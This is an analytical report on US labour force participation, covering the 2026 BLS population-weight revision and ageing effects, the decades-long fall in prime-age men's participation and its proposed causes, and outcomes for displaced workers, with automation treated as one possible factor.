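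This is close to the estimate of 20,000 that Wolfers cites from the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, two Washington think tanks. If the adult population grew by 250,000 a month, the same formula would give 96,000 jobs, near the old rule of thumb of 100,000. If it grew by only 60,000, employers could cut 17,000 jobs a month without raising unemployment. Immigration accounts for most of the difference between these cases, and the official population figures may be too high if more people are leaving the country than arriving. Wolfers cites a projection that the US population might shrink in 2026.

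The formula fits 2026 fairly well. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month, according to Xinhua, when 23,000 were needed to hold unemployment steady. The number of unemployed people should therefore have fallen by about 530,000 between December and November, or 0.3% of the labour force. The unemployment rate actually fell by 0.4 points.

Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas told the *New York Times*, in remarks that Rainey quoted, that in the "new normal" job growth would be slow and productivity growth would make up more of the difference. Such an economy can look as if machines are replacing workers even when job growth is slow because of a shortage of new workers.

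### What lowered participation in the first half of 2026

The participation rate was between 62.4% and 62.7% from early 2023 until late 2025, then fell by about 0.9 points in the six months to June. Excluding the pandemic, that left it at its lowest level since 1976. Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed divided the decline into three parts: a change in how the BLS weights its survey, the ageing of the population, and changes in participation among people of a given age.

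The method relies on the overall rate being an average. If *s* is an age group's share of the adult population and *p* its participation rate, the overall rate *P* is the sum of *s* × *p* over all the groups. It can therefore fall in two ways. People within a group can become less likely to take part, or a group with low participation can become a larger share of the population. With bars for the average of the December and June values, the change is:

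Δ*P* = Σ *s̄* Δ*p* + Σ (*p̄* − *P̄*) Δ*s*

The table below uses Bick's figures for the rates and shares. The two columns on the right multiply them out, in percentage points.

| Age | Participation, June 2026 | Change since December | Share of adults, June 2026 | Change since December | Effect of changed participation | Effect of changed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 55.2% | −0.27 | 14.4% | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
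| 25–54 | 83.3% | −0.47 | 47.3% | −0.55 | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| 55–64 | 66.2% | −0.68 | 14.7% | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 65 and over | 19.0% | +0.13 | 23.6% | +0.84 | +0.03 | −0.36 |
| All | 61.6% | −0.82 | 100% | | −0.33 | −0.49 |

The share of the population aged 65 and over rose by 0.84 points. This group's participation rate is about 43 points below the average, so its growth took 0.36 points (0.0084 × 43) off the overall rate, even though its members became slightly more likely to work. Altogether, the changed age mix accounts for 0.49 points of the fall. The calculated total fall is 0.82 points, a little below the published 0.90, because seasonally adjusted figures do not add up exactly across groups.

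Most of the change in the age mix came from revised population estimates. The BLS weights its survey respondents so that the sample matches the estimated population. The estimates it adopted in January 2026 used a new method and assumed less immigration, and they raised the share of people aged 65 and over by 0.62 percentage points in one month. In each of the three previous Januaries the change was at most 0.14 points, and ordinary ageing adds about 0.04 points a month.

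Bick extended each group's trend from 2025 and treated January's departure from it as the effect of the revision. This gave him the following split:

| Cause of the fall, December 2025 to June 2026 | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of population weights | −0.35 | 43% |
| Ageing of the population | −0.14 | 16% |
| Changes within age groups | −0.33 | 41% |

So the largest part of the fall did not happen in 2026. If the new weights are more accurate than the old ones, the country was already older in 2025 than the old weights implied, and the reported participation rate for that year was too high.

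The revision also accounts for most of the missing million workers. Cutting the participation rate of 275 million adults by 0.35 percentage points lowers the estimated labour force by about 960,000 people. The year from November 2025 looks very different with that correction, although the figures are rough.

| November 2025 to November 2026 | Published change | Change without the revision |
|---|---|---|
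| Labour force | −1.0 million | −0.1 million |
| Employed | −0.1 million | +0.8 million |
| Unemployed | −1.0 million | −0.9 million |

In the published figures, employment hardly changed and a million unemployed people seem to have left the labour force. Without the revision, the labour force was about flat, and employment rose by nearly as much as unemployment fell. Employers' reports also support a rise in employment, showing 71,000 new jobs a month for eleven months, or about 780,000 in total. The experimental series that Berger relies on, which has no January break, points the same way.

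### Did people give up in June?

Only the 0.33 points that Bick attributes to changes within age groups could reflect discouragement. Until May these changes had contributed just 0.09 points. Almost all the rest came in June, when the prime-age participation rate fell by about 0.6 points. Prime-age people make up nearly half of all adults, so that drop alone was enough to lower the overall rate by 0.28 points. Outside the early months of the pandemic, the prime-age rate had not changed that much in a single month since January 1968. The number of people outside the labour force rose from 104.98 million to 105.81 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Not in Labor Force* (2026).

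Bick was cautious about the June figure because monthly rates are noisy and the drop mostly undid a rise over the previous months. He proposed watching the next few reports. If prime-age participation settled near its usual level, the June drop was probably a correction. If it kept falling, prime-age adults really were withdrawing from the labor force.

The prime-age participation rate fell in June, but most of that drop had been reversed by the autumn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026) gives 83.9% for May, 83.3% for June, 83.4% for July and August, and 83.7% for September. In October, 21.1 million prime-age people were outside the labour force, which implies a rate of about 83.8% before seasonal adjustment if the prime-age share of adults had not changed since June. The total number of people outside the labour force had also returned to 105.0 million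 in October, about the same as in May, even though the population had aged by five months.

The same calculation works for the overall participation rate, which fell 0.6 points, from 62.4% in December to 61.8% in November. The January revision accounts for 0.35 points of the fall and eleven months of ageing for another 0.2 to 0.25, which leaves almost nothing for changes in behaviour. Published rates are rounded to a tenth of a point, so behaviour could still have changed the rate by 0.1 points, but the sharp withdrawal that worried people in the summer is no longer visible.

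The policy research group Employ America (2026) had reached a similar view before the rebound, comparing July 2025 with July 2026 and using narrower age bands than Bick's. Of a 0.80-point fall in participation, changes in the age mix accounted for 0.55 points and lower participation among people aged 65 and over for another 0.11. Lower participation among younger people accounted for only about 0.14 points. This differs from Bick's result mostly because the two cover different dates. Over the year to June, Bick finds that ageing lowered participation by 0.25 points, and adding the January revision of 0.35 brings the total to 0.60 of the 0.77-point fall.

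Other economists have given more weight to discouragement. In *Digging Deeper Into Declining Labor Force Participation*, an analysis for the Atlanta Fed of the year to August 2025, Hotchkiss divided adults into five groups by age, place of birth and time in the country. Participation had fallen in most of the groups, and she suggested that workers might be losing hope of finding a job. Temporary employment was declining, and more workers were reporting that jobs were hard to get.

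Her grouping probably exaggerates the change in behaviour, because it puts all native-born people aged 55 and over together. In Bick's June figures, the combined participation rate for people aged 55 to 64 and those aged 65 and over is 37.1%. If one in every hundred adults moved from the younger band to the older, the combined rate would drop to 35.9%, even if participation within each band stayed the same. The economist Jed Kolko found that this kind of ageing, not earlier retirement, explains the recent decline in participation among people over 55, according to Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data*.

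Widespread discouragement also seems unlikely. If hundreds of thousands of job seekers had given up, the number of people outside the labour force who want a job should have risen. Instead, it fell from 6.2 million in May to 5.9 million in July, Axios reported, and was 6.0 million in October. The number of discouraged workers stayed between 414,000 and 448,000 from August to October.

In the summer, economists at banks offered other explanations, which Fanzeres (2026) collected for Bloomberg in *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job*. Bank of America's economists thought that a rise of more than 35% in share prices over two years had let people retire early. This may be true of people like Eckard, but the evidence is mixed. Participation among people aged 65 and over rose slightly in Bick's figures for the first half of 2026 but fell in Employ America's for the year to July.

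Immigration affects the number of workers more than the participation rate. About 66% of foreign-born adults take part in the labour force, compared with about 61% of native-born adults. If the foreign-born share of adults fell by one point, the participation rate would fall by only 0.05 points. But one percent of the adult population is 2.8 million people, and if that many immigrants left the country, the labour force would shrink by about 1.8 million. Immigrants who stay but stop working for fear of arrest would lower the rate much more, and Hotchkiss suspected that some longer-settled immigrants were doing so.

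Veronica Clark of Citigroup noted that participation had also dipped the previous summer and recovered in the autumn, which suggested that the BLS's seasonal adjustment was at fault. Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley expected participation to recover for similar reasons and saw a risk that unemployment would rise as people returned. Participation recovered from 61.4% in July to 61.9% in October without a rise in unemployment, so those who came back, or others in their place, found work.

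### The longer run

Over several years, ageing affects participation more than anything else. The St. Louis Fed finds that US participation fell by 1.5 percentage points between June 2019 and June 2026, while the changing age mix alone would have lowered it by 1.7 points. So people of a given age had, on average, become slightly more likely to work or look for work.

From 1999 to 2022, the share of adults who neither worked nor looked for work at any time in the year rose 6.8 points, from 28.7% to 35.5%. Retirement accounted for 4.9 points of the increase, study for 1.6, illness or disability for 0.6 and other reasons for 0.4, while the share looking after a home or family fell by 0.7. Most of the increase from study had come by 2010. After that, retirement accounted for nearly all the growth, as the large generation born between 1946 and 1964 reached 65.

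Forecasters expect participation to keep falling for the same reason. Hornstein and Kudlyak, whose model of 44 groups also predicts lower unemployment, expect the trend participation rate to fall by about 1.5 percentage points over the next two decades. The BLS projects the same fall in half the time, from 62.6% in 2024 to 61.1% in 2034, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website. That would mean 4.3 million fewer workers in 2034 than at the 2024 rate. Part of the difference may be that Hornstein and Kudlyak account for rising education, since educated people are more likely to work.

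The BLS expects participation to rise in every age band from 55 up, including from 65.9% to 68.6% among people aged 55 to 64 and from 8.6% to 10.2% among those aged 75 and over. But the overall rate for people aged 55 and over would fall from 38.4% to 36.9%, because those aged 75 and over, who participate least, would grow from 9.2% of the population to 12.5%. The BLS expects a small decline at prime age, from 83.6% to 82.8%. It expects the steepest fall among people under 25, from 55.9% to 53.6%, which Indeed Hiring Lab links partly to a shortage of entry-level openings.

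The participation rate was 61.8% in November 2026. In two years it had dropped by 0.8 of the 1.5 points that the BLS projected for the whole decade, although nearly half of that drop came from the January revision. The BLS assumed full employment in 2034 and the policies of 2024, so its projection leaves out the fall in immigration since then. The projection is also based on past trends, so its figure of 61.1% for 2034 doesn't account for machines that could do most jobs.

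### How much of the rise could technology explain?

A rough upper figure is how many fewer people would have been outside the labour force in 2022 if people of each age had participated at the same rate as in 1999. For people aged 55 and over the answer is none, because they had become more likely to work. They added to the total only because there were more of them. The share of people aged 55 to 64 who were outside the labour force all year fell from 34.6% in 1999 to 31.8% in 2022, and the share among those aged 65 and over fell from 82.8% to 77.4%.

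Between 1999 and 2022, the share of prime-age men outside the labour force rose from 7.1% to 10.9%, and of prime-age women from 18.7% to 21.0%, which adds about 3.9 million people. Non-participation for reasons other than study also rose among people under 25, adding perhaps 600,000. Together these groups make up about 4.5 million people, a quarter of the 6.8-point rise and 5% of everyone outside the labour force in 2022. Technology could explain only part of this increase, because ill health, the cost of childcare, imports and everything else that changed over those 23 years also played a part. The increase would also be smaller if measured from a more ordinary year, since 1999 was a boom year in which non-participation was at its lowest since at least 1987.

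The figure could be too low for two reasons. First, young people may stay in education longer because employers have automated or moved abroad the jobs that school-leavers used to get. Counting all the growth in study among people under 25, about 5.1 million, would more than double the total to about 9.6 million. Second, the figure counts only net changes. If machines pushed some people in their fifties out of work while better health kept others in it, the survey would show only the difference. Comparisons between places, like Lerch's study of robots, can detect such losses.

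Still, only about 3.9 million of the original 105 million people are extra non-participants of prime age. Men account for 2.4 million of them, and the share of prime-age men outside the labour force was already rising before 1999, from 5.4% in 1987.

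## Why have more men of prime working age left the labour force?

In the 1950s, an average of 2.9% of American men aged 25 to 54 were outside the labour force. By 2023 the share was 10.9%, according to *Pulled Out or Pushed Out?*, a San Francisco Fed working paper by Bengali, Daly and colleagues (2025). At the 1960 rate, about 5 million more of these men would have been in the labour force in 2023.

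Prime-age men are the best evidence for the argument about AI, because few men retire at 40, and their participation fell through good and bad decades while output per hour more than tripled. The San Francisco Fed's *How Labor Force Participation Has Diverged Across Genders* (2026), which summarises Hornstein and Kudlyak's model, puts the fall in trend participation among men of all ages at 10.1 points between 1976 and 2024. Ageing lowered participation by about 4 points, and rising education raised it by about 3. Lower participation among men of the same age and education took off another 9 points, almost entirely because each new generation started at a lower rate than the one before.

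Most of the decline in prime-age men's participation came before the surge in Chinese imports and most of the spread of industrial robots, the causes people usually blame. *What's really going on with men and work?*, a brief from the American Institute for Boys and Men, reports that participation fell about five points between the 1950s and 2000, from about 97% to 92%, and has fallen only three more since, to 89%.

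Men with less education have left at much higher rates. By 2023 about 16% of prime-age men with a high school education or less were outside the labour force, compared with 6% of college graduates. AIBM reports that participation has fallen by about 8 points in the first group and 3 points in the second since 1976. The participation gap between men with advanced degrees and men who had not finished high school has grown even more, from 3.2 points in 1965 to 17.6 points in 2015, according to *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men* (Binder and Bound, 2019). Among men born in the United States, the 2015 gap was 31.5 points.

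The decline also differs by race, as Bengali and colleagues' approximate figures show.

| Prime-age men | Outside the labour force, late 1970s | Outside the labour force, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5% | 10% |
| Black | 11% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 9% |

Immigration probably held down non-participation among Hispanic men, because many of them came to the country to work. Participation fell most among Black men without a high school diploma, dropping by 30 to 40 percentage points after the 1960s.

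### What wages can show

The reservation wage, the lowest a person would accept, can help show whether these men left because employers needed them less or because they became less willing to work. Suppose 97 of 100 men would work for $21 an hour, but only 90 would work for $17. If employers need them less and the going wage falls from $21 to $17, seven men stop working, so wages and participation fall together.

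Now suppose employers want as many workers as before, but seven men start insisting on $25, perhaps because their parents will support them or their joints hurt more. Participation again falls by seven, but pay stays at $21 or rises as employers compete for the men who are still willing.

At first sight, the figures suggest that demand for less-educated workers weakened. Between 1973 and 2015, the typical hourly pay of prime-age men with only a high school diploma fell 18.2%, from $21.40 to $17.50 in 2017 prices, while their participation fell from nearly universal to 85.3%. College graduates earned 1.26 times as much per hour as high school graduates in 1980 and 1.68 times in 2015.

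Binder and Bound checked two things that could distort that comparison. First, only men with jobs have a wage, so if the worst-paid leave, the average rises even if nobody gets a raise. Estimating wages for men without jobs changed the trends only slightly. Second, the share of prime-age men who had not finished high school fell from nearly 40% in the late 1960s to about 10% by the 2010s, so those still in that group might be less able than their predecessors. But tests of cognitive and other skills in two national samples, of people born in 1959–65 and in 1980–84, showed little sign of that.

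The timing only partly fits the demand explanation, though. Pay for men without degrees fell for about twenty years after 1973, rose for roughly a decade from 1994, and then stagnated, while participation fell throughout. By the test, the fall in participation looks like weaker demand in the 1970s and 1980s and like less willingness to work in the late 1990s.

Participation also fell by more than the pay cut would predict. Juhn, Murphy and Topel compared regions and years from the late 1960s to the late 1980s and found that a 10% fall in pay reduced the labour supplied by the least skilled men by about 4%. At that rate, an 18% pay cut would lower participation by about 7 points, from perhaps 97% to 90%, which leaves nearly 5 points unexplained. Even that estimated response is high by historical standards. Between 1900 and 1970, wages rose enormously in the United States, Canada, Britain and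 Germany, but prime-age men's participation fell slightly, so it is odd that a moderate pay cut should have driven out so many.

Binder and Bound argue that a man whose plant closes loses his job, finds few others that use his skills, and lives in a town where further closures often follow. The textbook model, in which he would face a slightly lower wage for the same job, leaves this out. The wage test can therefore understate weak demand, because some of the damage doesn't show up in anyone's pay.

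Relative pay may matter too. In a Boston Fed study, *Wage Inequality and the Rise in Labor Force Exit*, Wu (2022) finds that the decline in non-college men's earnings relative to other workers accounted for 44% of the rise in the rate at which they left the labour force between 1980 and 2019. The decline in their real earnings alone accounted for only 18%. Even where a state's median pay had not changed, these men were more likely to leave if top earners there had pulled ahead. This suggests that some men reject wages their fathers would have accepted because those wages now bring less status, but it does not prove it, since states where top pay rose sharply may differ in other ways. If relative pay does have this effect, it is harder to separate changes in labour demand from changes in men's willingness to work, because a change in demand for other people's labour would raise the lowest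 wage these men would accept.

### How economists rank the causes

In 2016 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, attributed the decline in prime-age men's participation mainly to weaker demand for less-educated men. The most thorough attempt to estimate how much each cause contributed is Abraham and Kearney's *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (2020). They study the employment rate of all adults, men and women, which fell from 64.3% in 1999 to 60.4% in 2018. For each possible cause, they look for a credible estimate of its effect and multiply it by how much the cause changed over those years, so a cause with a strong effect that hardly changed gets a small share.

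"Explaining the Decline in the U.S. Employment-to-Population Ratio" ranks weaker demand for labour as the most important cause, chiefly because of Chinese imports and robots. Reduced labour supply comes second, mostly because of disability insurance. Higher minimum wages and more people with prison records made modest contributions. The paper does not rank childcare problems, better leisure technology, changing norms, opioids, occupational licensing or a less fluid job market, because the evidence on them is not strong enough.

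A 2025 version of *‘Nobody Wants to Work Anymore’*, by the economists Remy Levin and Daniela Vidart, attributes 35% of the fall in the employment rate to demand and another 10% to the other causes it quantifies, and concludes that more than half is unexplained. This understates a little how much the known causes explain. They account for about 1.7 points of the 3.8-point fall, but part of that fall came from ageing, and these causes were meant to explain why people of a given age work less. Falling employment among people under 55 lowered the rate by 2.7 points, or 3.2 if one also allows for rising education, and the known causes explain more than half of either figure.

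The 35% includes the effect of imports, so it is an upper limit on the effect of machines. It also covers only the period since 1999, and Abraham and Kearney say the causes of the earlier decline among men may have been different.

Between 1999 and 2018, the employment rate of women aged 35 to 44 with only a high school diploma fell by 9.0 percentage points, from 73.6% to 64.6%. The rate for men of the same age and schooling fell by 5.3 points. An explanation that applies only to men would leave the larger fall among these women unexplained.

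### Disability benefits, health and prison

Social Security Disability Insurance pays people whose health prevents them from working, and recipients can lose it if they start earning too much. To measure how many recipients would otherwise work, economists compare them with applicants who were turned down. One study used the fact that applicants are randomly assigned to examiners, some of whom are stricter than others. Prime-age men with borderline cases who were denied benefits were 40 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force than those who received them.

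Binder and Bound treat this as a lower limit because applying may itself discourage work. Applicants have to stay out of work to qualify, and a long gap puts employers off. For an upper limit, they assume one rejected applicant for every recipient and add the estimated effects on both, which gives 80 points per recipient. Even at this upper limit, growth in the programme between 1975–84 and 2008–17 explains almost none of the rise in non-participation among men who did not finish high school. It explains little of the rise among high school graduates under 45, and up to a quarter among those aged 45 to 54.

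The Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. The share of prime-age men on disability insurance rose from 1% in 1967 to 3% in 2014, while their participation fell by 7.5 points. Applying the two limits to those figures attributes 0.8 to 1.6 points of the fall, or between a tenth and a fifth, to disability insurance. Some of that may be due to weak demand for workers, since other studies find that more people go onto disability benefits where jobs disappear.

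Poor health could keep many more men out of work than benefits do. The Institute for Family Studies' *Scarred Boys, Idle Men* agrees with the Council that benefits matter little, but objects that the Council never considered men who are too ill to work and receive no benefits. In 2017 the economist Alan Krueger, a former chair of the Council, reported that nearly half of prime-age men outside the labour force took pain medication every day, and that about two-thirds of those were on a prescription drug. He also found that participation fell more in counties where doctors prescribed more opioids, and estimated that the growth in prescribing from 1999 to 2015 could account for about a fifth of the decline in men's participation over that period.

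Krueger's survey figures do not show whether men's pain came before or after they stopped working. Pain leads some men to stop working, but men who have stopped may also hurt more or have more time to see doctors. The county comparison is better evidence, though doctors may also prescribe more in places where heavy industry has left behind both injuries and unemployment. Abraham and Kearney knew of this research but still left opioids out of their ranking of causes. Opioids also cannot explain the five-point fall in participation before 2000.

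Prison records raise a similar problem of timing. Their effect may well be large for Black men and men who left school early, but participation in those groups was falling for decades before the prison population grew sharply. In 2014, between 6.0% and 7.7% of prime-age men had been in prison, as had more than a quarter of those who had not finished high school. Employers say they are reluctant to hire former prisoners. In Harris County, Texas, where defendants are assigned to courtrooms by chance, which partly determines how long they are locked up, each extra year behind bars lowered later employment by 3.6 percentage points. If 7% of men had served two years each, that would lower the employment rate of prime-age men by about half a point. Binder and Bound refuse to make such an estimate, partly because the effect varies so much between groups and partly because employers who cannot check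 records may avoid hiring anyone who resembles a former prisoner.

### What the men themselves say

Few of these men say they can't find work. Scott Winship made this the central point of a 2017 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Most said they were disabled, studying, retired or looking after a home, and did not report wanting a job. Similarly, only one in nine prime-age non-participants wants a job in the official figures for 2026. If employers had turned these men away, more of them would probably say so.

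Illness, study and fatherhood are hard to accept as a full explanation, because they also affect men with degrees, while the decline is largely confined to men without them. If men were simply choosing other ways of life, the decline should have been greatest among the well-off, who can best afford to stop working. Scott Alexander tried to reconcile these facts with the example of an imaginary factory worker whose bad back becomes a reason to stop working only after his plant closes.

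The reservation wage, the lowest wage a person will work for, makes the idea more precise. Suppose back pain makes a man unwilling to work for less than $19 an hour. At the 1973 wage of $21.40 he has a job. At the 2015 wage of $17.50, with the same back pain, he is outside the labour force and truthfully tells the interviewer that he has a bad back. An economist would correctly attribute his absence to a fall in demand, even though the survey correctly records an illness.

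Alexander's account is plausible, but it would fit nearly any set of answers, because any reason men give for not working could conceal a poor job offer. AIBM finds that illness has become a slightly less common reason among prime-age men over the past thirty years, while caring, study and retirement have become more common. Alexander's account might instead lead us to expect more non-participants to blame their health as the jobs open to them got worse. The rise in study, at least, looks real. Bengali and colleagues find that study explains much of the participation gap between Millennials in their twenties and earlier generations, and that this part of the gap closes by about age 40.

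Caring is a less clear cause. More men in each generation give it as their reason, and the same paper finds that fathers' tendency to be in the labour force is weaker when someone else in the household works. Its interpretation is that caring draws men out of the labour force, and does so more than it used to. But its estimates, added together, point to a somewhat different conclusion. Among Millennials with another earner at home, men with only children under six are 1.9 percentage points less likely to be outside the labour force than men without children. Among baby boomers the difference was 0.6 points. Fathers with working partners are therefore not the main reason why Millennial men participate less.

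Prime-age men without a college education who work little or not at all do not seem to be living in comfortable early retirement. Binder and Bound examined those who had worked no more than 13 weeks in a year and found that their own earnings averaged at most $1,300. Among those aged 25 to 34, other people in the household brought in 82% to 86% of its income. Disability benefits were the largest source of income for only 25% to 30% of the households of men aged 45 to 54. The Council of Economic Advisers had found that fewer than a quarter of non-participating men had a working wife, so many of the other earners must be parents or other relatives. About 30% of the White high school graduates in Binder and Bound's group and 44% of the Black ones lived in poverty.

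Many of the men also go back to work. Among White high school graduates who stopped working, 51% were working again after three months and 77% after a year. Among those already out of work when the survey began, 49% had worked again within a year. The survey counted anyone without work for a whole month as out, including men who were looking, so these figures overstate how quickly men outside the labour force return to work. Still, they suggest that a good part of the 10.9% are men who work on and off, and that much of the rise since the 1950s may not be permanent departures.

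### Marriage and leisure

Bryan Caplan, who saw no link between technology and the national participation rate, argues that men work partly to attract a wife and support a family, so a job is worth less to them when fewer men marry. Binder and Bound had already made a more detailed case for the same mechanism. Since 1970 the married share of White high school graduates over 35 has dropped by 30 points. By 2015 more than a quarter of White men aged 25 to 34 without a college education, and 40% of Black men, lived with a parent, which makes it possible to get by without a wage.

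To see how much this might matter, they divided men into those living with a parent, those who were married, and other single men, and broke down the fall in participation since 1970. Lower participation among married men accounted for about a quarter of the fall at ages 25 to 34, and for less than half in every age group. The rest came from lower participation among single men and from a drop in the share of men who were married, since married men are more likely to participate.

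There are good reasons to doubt that marriage is the main cause. Men without steady work find it harder to marry, so the figures would look the same if lost jobs had caused the decline in marriage, and economists have found that marriage fell in places exposed to Chinese imports. When Bengali and colleagues adjusted for marital status, education, race and where men live, the gaps between generations hardly changed. About 34% of baby boomers up to the age of 42 were unmarried, against 59% of Millennials, and unmarried men were 5 to 6 points more likely to be outside the labour force. As a rough estimate, the decline in marriage would therefore directly add 1.2 to 1.5 points to the share of men outside the labour force, even if marriage accounted for the whole gap between single and married men. Women also lost even more employment than men after 1999, which a lack of wives to support cannot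 explain.

A defender of Caplan could reply that adjusting for marital status misses part of marriage's effect on work. A man of 25 who expects to marry at 30 has more reason to build a career than one who expects never to marry, though the survey counts both as single. That is a fair point, but nobody has measured these expectations well enough to show how much they affect whether men work.

Binder and Bound argue that the causes of the decline reinforce one another, so marriage doesn't explain it alone. For example, a man of 28 who loses a well-paid job when a plant closes has worse prospects of marrying, so he moves in with his parents. With housing and no family to support, he can hold out for a better job than the ones on offer, and if his health is poor he may apply for disability benefits. The decline therefore can't be divided into separate shares for imports, marriage and benefits.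 Abraham and Kearney give the same warning about their own ranking of causes, since fewer workers who lost jobs to trade would have left the labour force if disability insurance had not existed.

This complicates the argument about AI. A modest loss of jobs to machines could lead many workers to leave the labour force, so economists may attribute too little of the decline to robots. But the outcome would also depend on families, benefits and courts, which vary by country and decade, so the same machines might do much less harm elsewhere.

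Better leisure is a weaker explanation. Aguiar and three co-authors attributed the unusually large withdrawal of young men since the early 2000s partly to better video games, which make time at home more attractive. Binder and Bound point out that the decline of marriage could explain the same withdrawal. Games of that quality arrived half a century after participation began to fall, so they could explain at most some of the later decline.

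### Do bad times in childhood keep men out of work later?

Men's participation kept falling in the late 1990s even though pay was rising, which is the hardest fact for any simple account to explain. Levin and Vidart (2026), in the current version of *‘Nobody Wants to Work Anymore’*, propose that men judge whether work is worthwhile by the labour market they saw while growing up. A boy born in 1975 saw pay fall for two decades among the men around him, so he would have had low expectations when he turned 25 in 2000, even though that was a good year.

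The test of this relies on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that began in 1968 with about 18,000 people in 5,000 American families and has followed them and their descendants ever since. The 2025 version, which looked only at wages, sets out the basic method. It takes men born in the United States between 1961 and 1994 and observes them at prime age, up to 2019. A separate government survey gives the average real wage of men in each state in each year. For a man born in year *b* and observed in year *t*, his lifetime experience is the average of those wages in his state of birth:

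*W* = (*w*<sub>b</sub> + … + *w*<sub>t</sub>) / (*t* − *b* + 1)

A man born in Iowa in 1981 and interviewed in 2010 is assigned the average of thirty yearly figures for Iowa, whether or not he still lives there. Using the state of birth matters because men can't choose it, while those who are keen to work may move to places with good jobs.

To remove other influences, the method then compares men from the same birth state in the same year, so a recession in Iowa in 2010 affects both sides of the comparison. It also compares each man with himself at other times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about him, such as his ability. The result shows whether a man becomes more or less likely to take part in the labour force as his own lifetime average changes, relative to men from the same state with a different history.

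The 2026 version extends this from wages to the male labour market more broadly, including unemployment. It finds that the experience a man had as a child accounts for nearly all the effect, as Ma (2026), in *Why men keep dropping out of the labor force*, reports for *Fortune*. Three further results are meant to show that beliefs are responsible:

- The effect persists among men who moved to another state, who face a different job market but carry the same memories.
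- The fortunes of men of the same race matter more, as one would expect if boys learn from men who resemble them.
- Men's expectations about their own pay and employment follow what they have lived through, and do not follow national unemployment or inflation.

The finding about movers is the most valuable because it helps show whether recessions change workers or leave jobs scarce for years, which most research on their lasting effects leaves in doubt. Abraham and Kearney describe a study which found that areas where unemployment rose one percentage point more in 2007–09 had employment rates 0.3 points lower in 2015, but they could not tell which of the two was the cause. Men who moved away as children no longer face the job market they left, so a continued shortage of jobs there is a much less likely explanation for them.

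Beliefs may not be the reason. A child who grows up in an economically depressed state may also have worse schools, poorer health and a more troubled home, and the effects stay with him when he moves. The same problem applies to race, since the pay of Black men in a state probably reflects how that state treated Black children. A man's low expectations could even be accurate, if he learned less as a child. The effect of childhood is also hard to isolate because a man's childhood experience is fixed once he grows up, so researchers can't measure its effect by comparing him with himself at different ages. They have to compare different men, who also differ in other ways.

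The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the 2025 version, a rise of 33 cents in the average hourly wage a man had experienced raised his probability of participating by 10 percentage points. By age 24, men born in 1961 had experienced an average wage about $2.50 higher than men born in 1971. Taken literally, the estimate implies a participation gap of about 75 points between them, which is absurd. The 2025 version called experience a "key driver" of the decline, while the 2026 version calls it "one cause", which seems wiser.

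Levin and Vidart conclude that short falls in demand for workers can lead to long falls in labour supply. In their account, the wage test gives the wrong answer for the 1990s because it uses only current pay, while the men were less willing to work because demand for their fathers' labour had fallen. The Economic Policy Institute also counts long stretches of high unemployment among the causes of the decline in men's participation, though it notes that prime-age participation as a whole has rebounded over the past decade. If Levin and Vidart are right, men who grew up during the wage growth of the late 1990s should be more willing to work than those born in the 1970s. The oldest of them are now in their thirties, and the evidence so far is mixed. Millennial men were much more likely than men of earlier generations to be outside the labour force in their late twenties, mostly because they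 were studying, but by their mid-thirties their participation had almost caught up with Generation X's.

Levin extended the idea to AI in an interview for Marketplace's *Labor force participation for prime-age men has dropped* (2026). He suggested that young men who read online that there will soon be no jobs may see no point in preparing for one, which would help make the prediction come true. His evidence covers only what boys saw happen to the men around them, and an online forecast may affect them much less than a father's lay-off. But his evidence suggests that the number of men outside the labour force today partly reflects the job market of the 1980s and 1990s. A boy who is ten in 2026 will reach prime age in 2041, so any such effect of AI on him would not show up in the prime-age figures until then.

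## Have workers displaced by machines and imports found other jobs?

Men's participation has been falling for seventy years for many reasons, so the decline can't show what happens to someone whose job a machine takes over. Other researchers have followed displaced workers, or the places where they live, for years afterwards, and found that most prime-age workers work again, often for less pay, while many older ones stop working.

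### What happens to people who lose a job

Every other January, US interviewers ask a national sample whether they lost a job in the past three calendar years because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the post. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 7.4 million people did between 2023 and 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey. Of these, 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years. This was their situation in January 2026:

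| Age | Displaced (millions) | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 2.19 | 72.9% | 18.1% | 9.0% |
| 55–64 | 0.75 | 57.3% | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| 65 and over | 0.33 | 38.6% | 12.4% | 48.9% |
| All aged 20 and over | 3.32 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |

These percentages do not measure the effect of losing a job, because the survey has no comparison group. Some people who lost a job at 63 would have retired anyway. Among displaced workers of prime age, 9.0% were outside the labour force, compared with about 16% of all prime-age adults, because people who have kept a job for three years are more attached to work than average. The 18.1% share who were unemployed is well above the national rate of about 4%, but some of them had lost their jobs only weeks before the interview.

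Pay is a bigger problem. Among those who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their earnings, 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier. More than a quarter had taken a pay cut of at least 20%. Other displaced workers had only part-time work. Together, these figures imply that roughly one in four long-tenured displaced workers had a full-time job that paid at least as much as the old one.

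According to the survey, about 480,000 prime-age adults displaced since January 2023 were outside the labour force in January 2026, including those who had held their jobs for less than three years. They made up about 2% of all prime-age non-participants, and they include people who lost jobs to bad management or a lack of customers as well as to machines. The figure excludes people displaced before 2023, so it doesn't rule out a larger number who left the labour force long ago.

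Office workers who lose their jobs seem less likely than factory workers to leave the labour force and more likely to be unemployed. Among displaced long-tenured office and administrative staff, 29.5% were unemployed and 6.7% were outside the labour force, compared with 13.0% and 21.9% of production workers. About the same share of both groups was back at work. The samples are small, but if the difference is real, a wave of office job losses would raise the unemployment rate more than earlier factory closures did.

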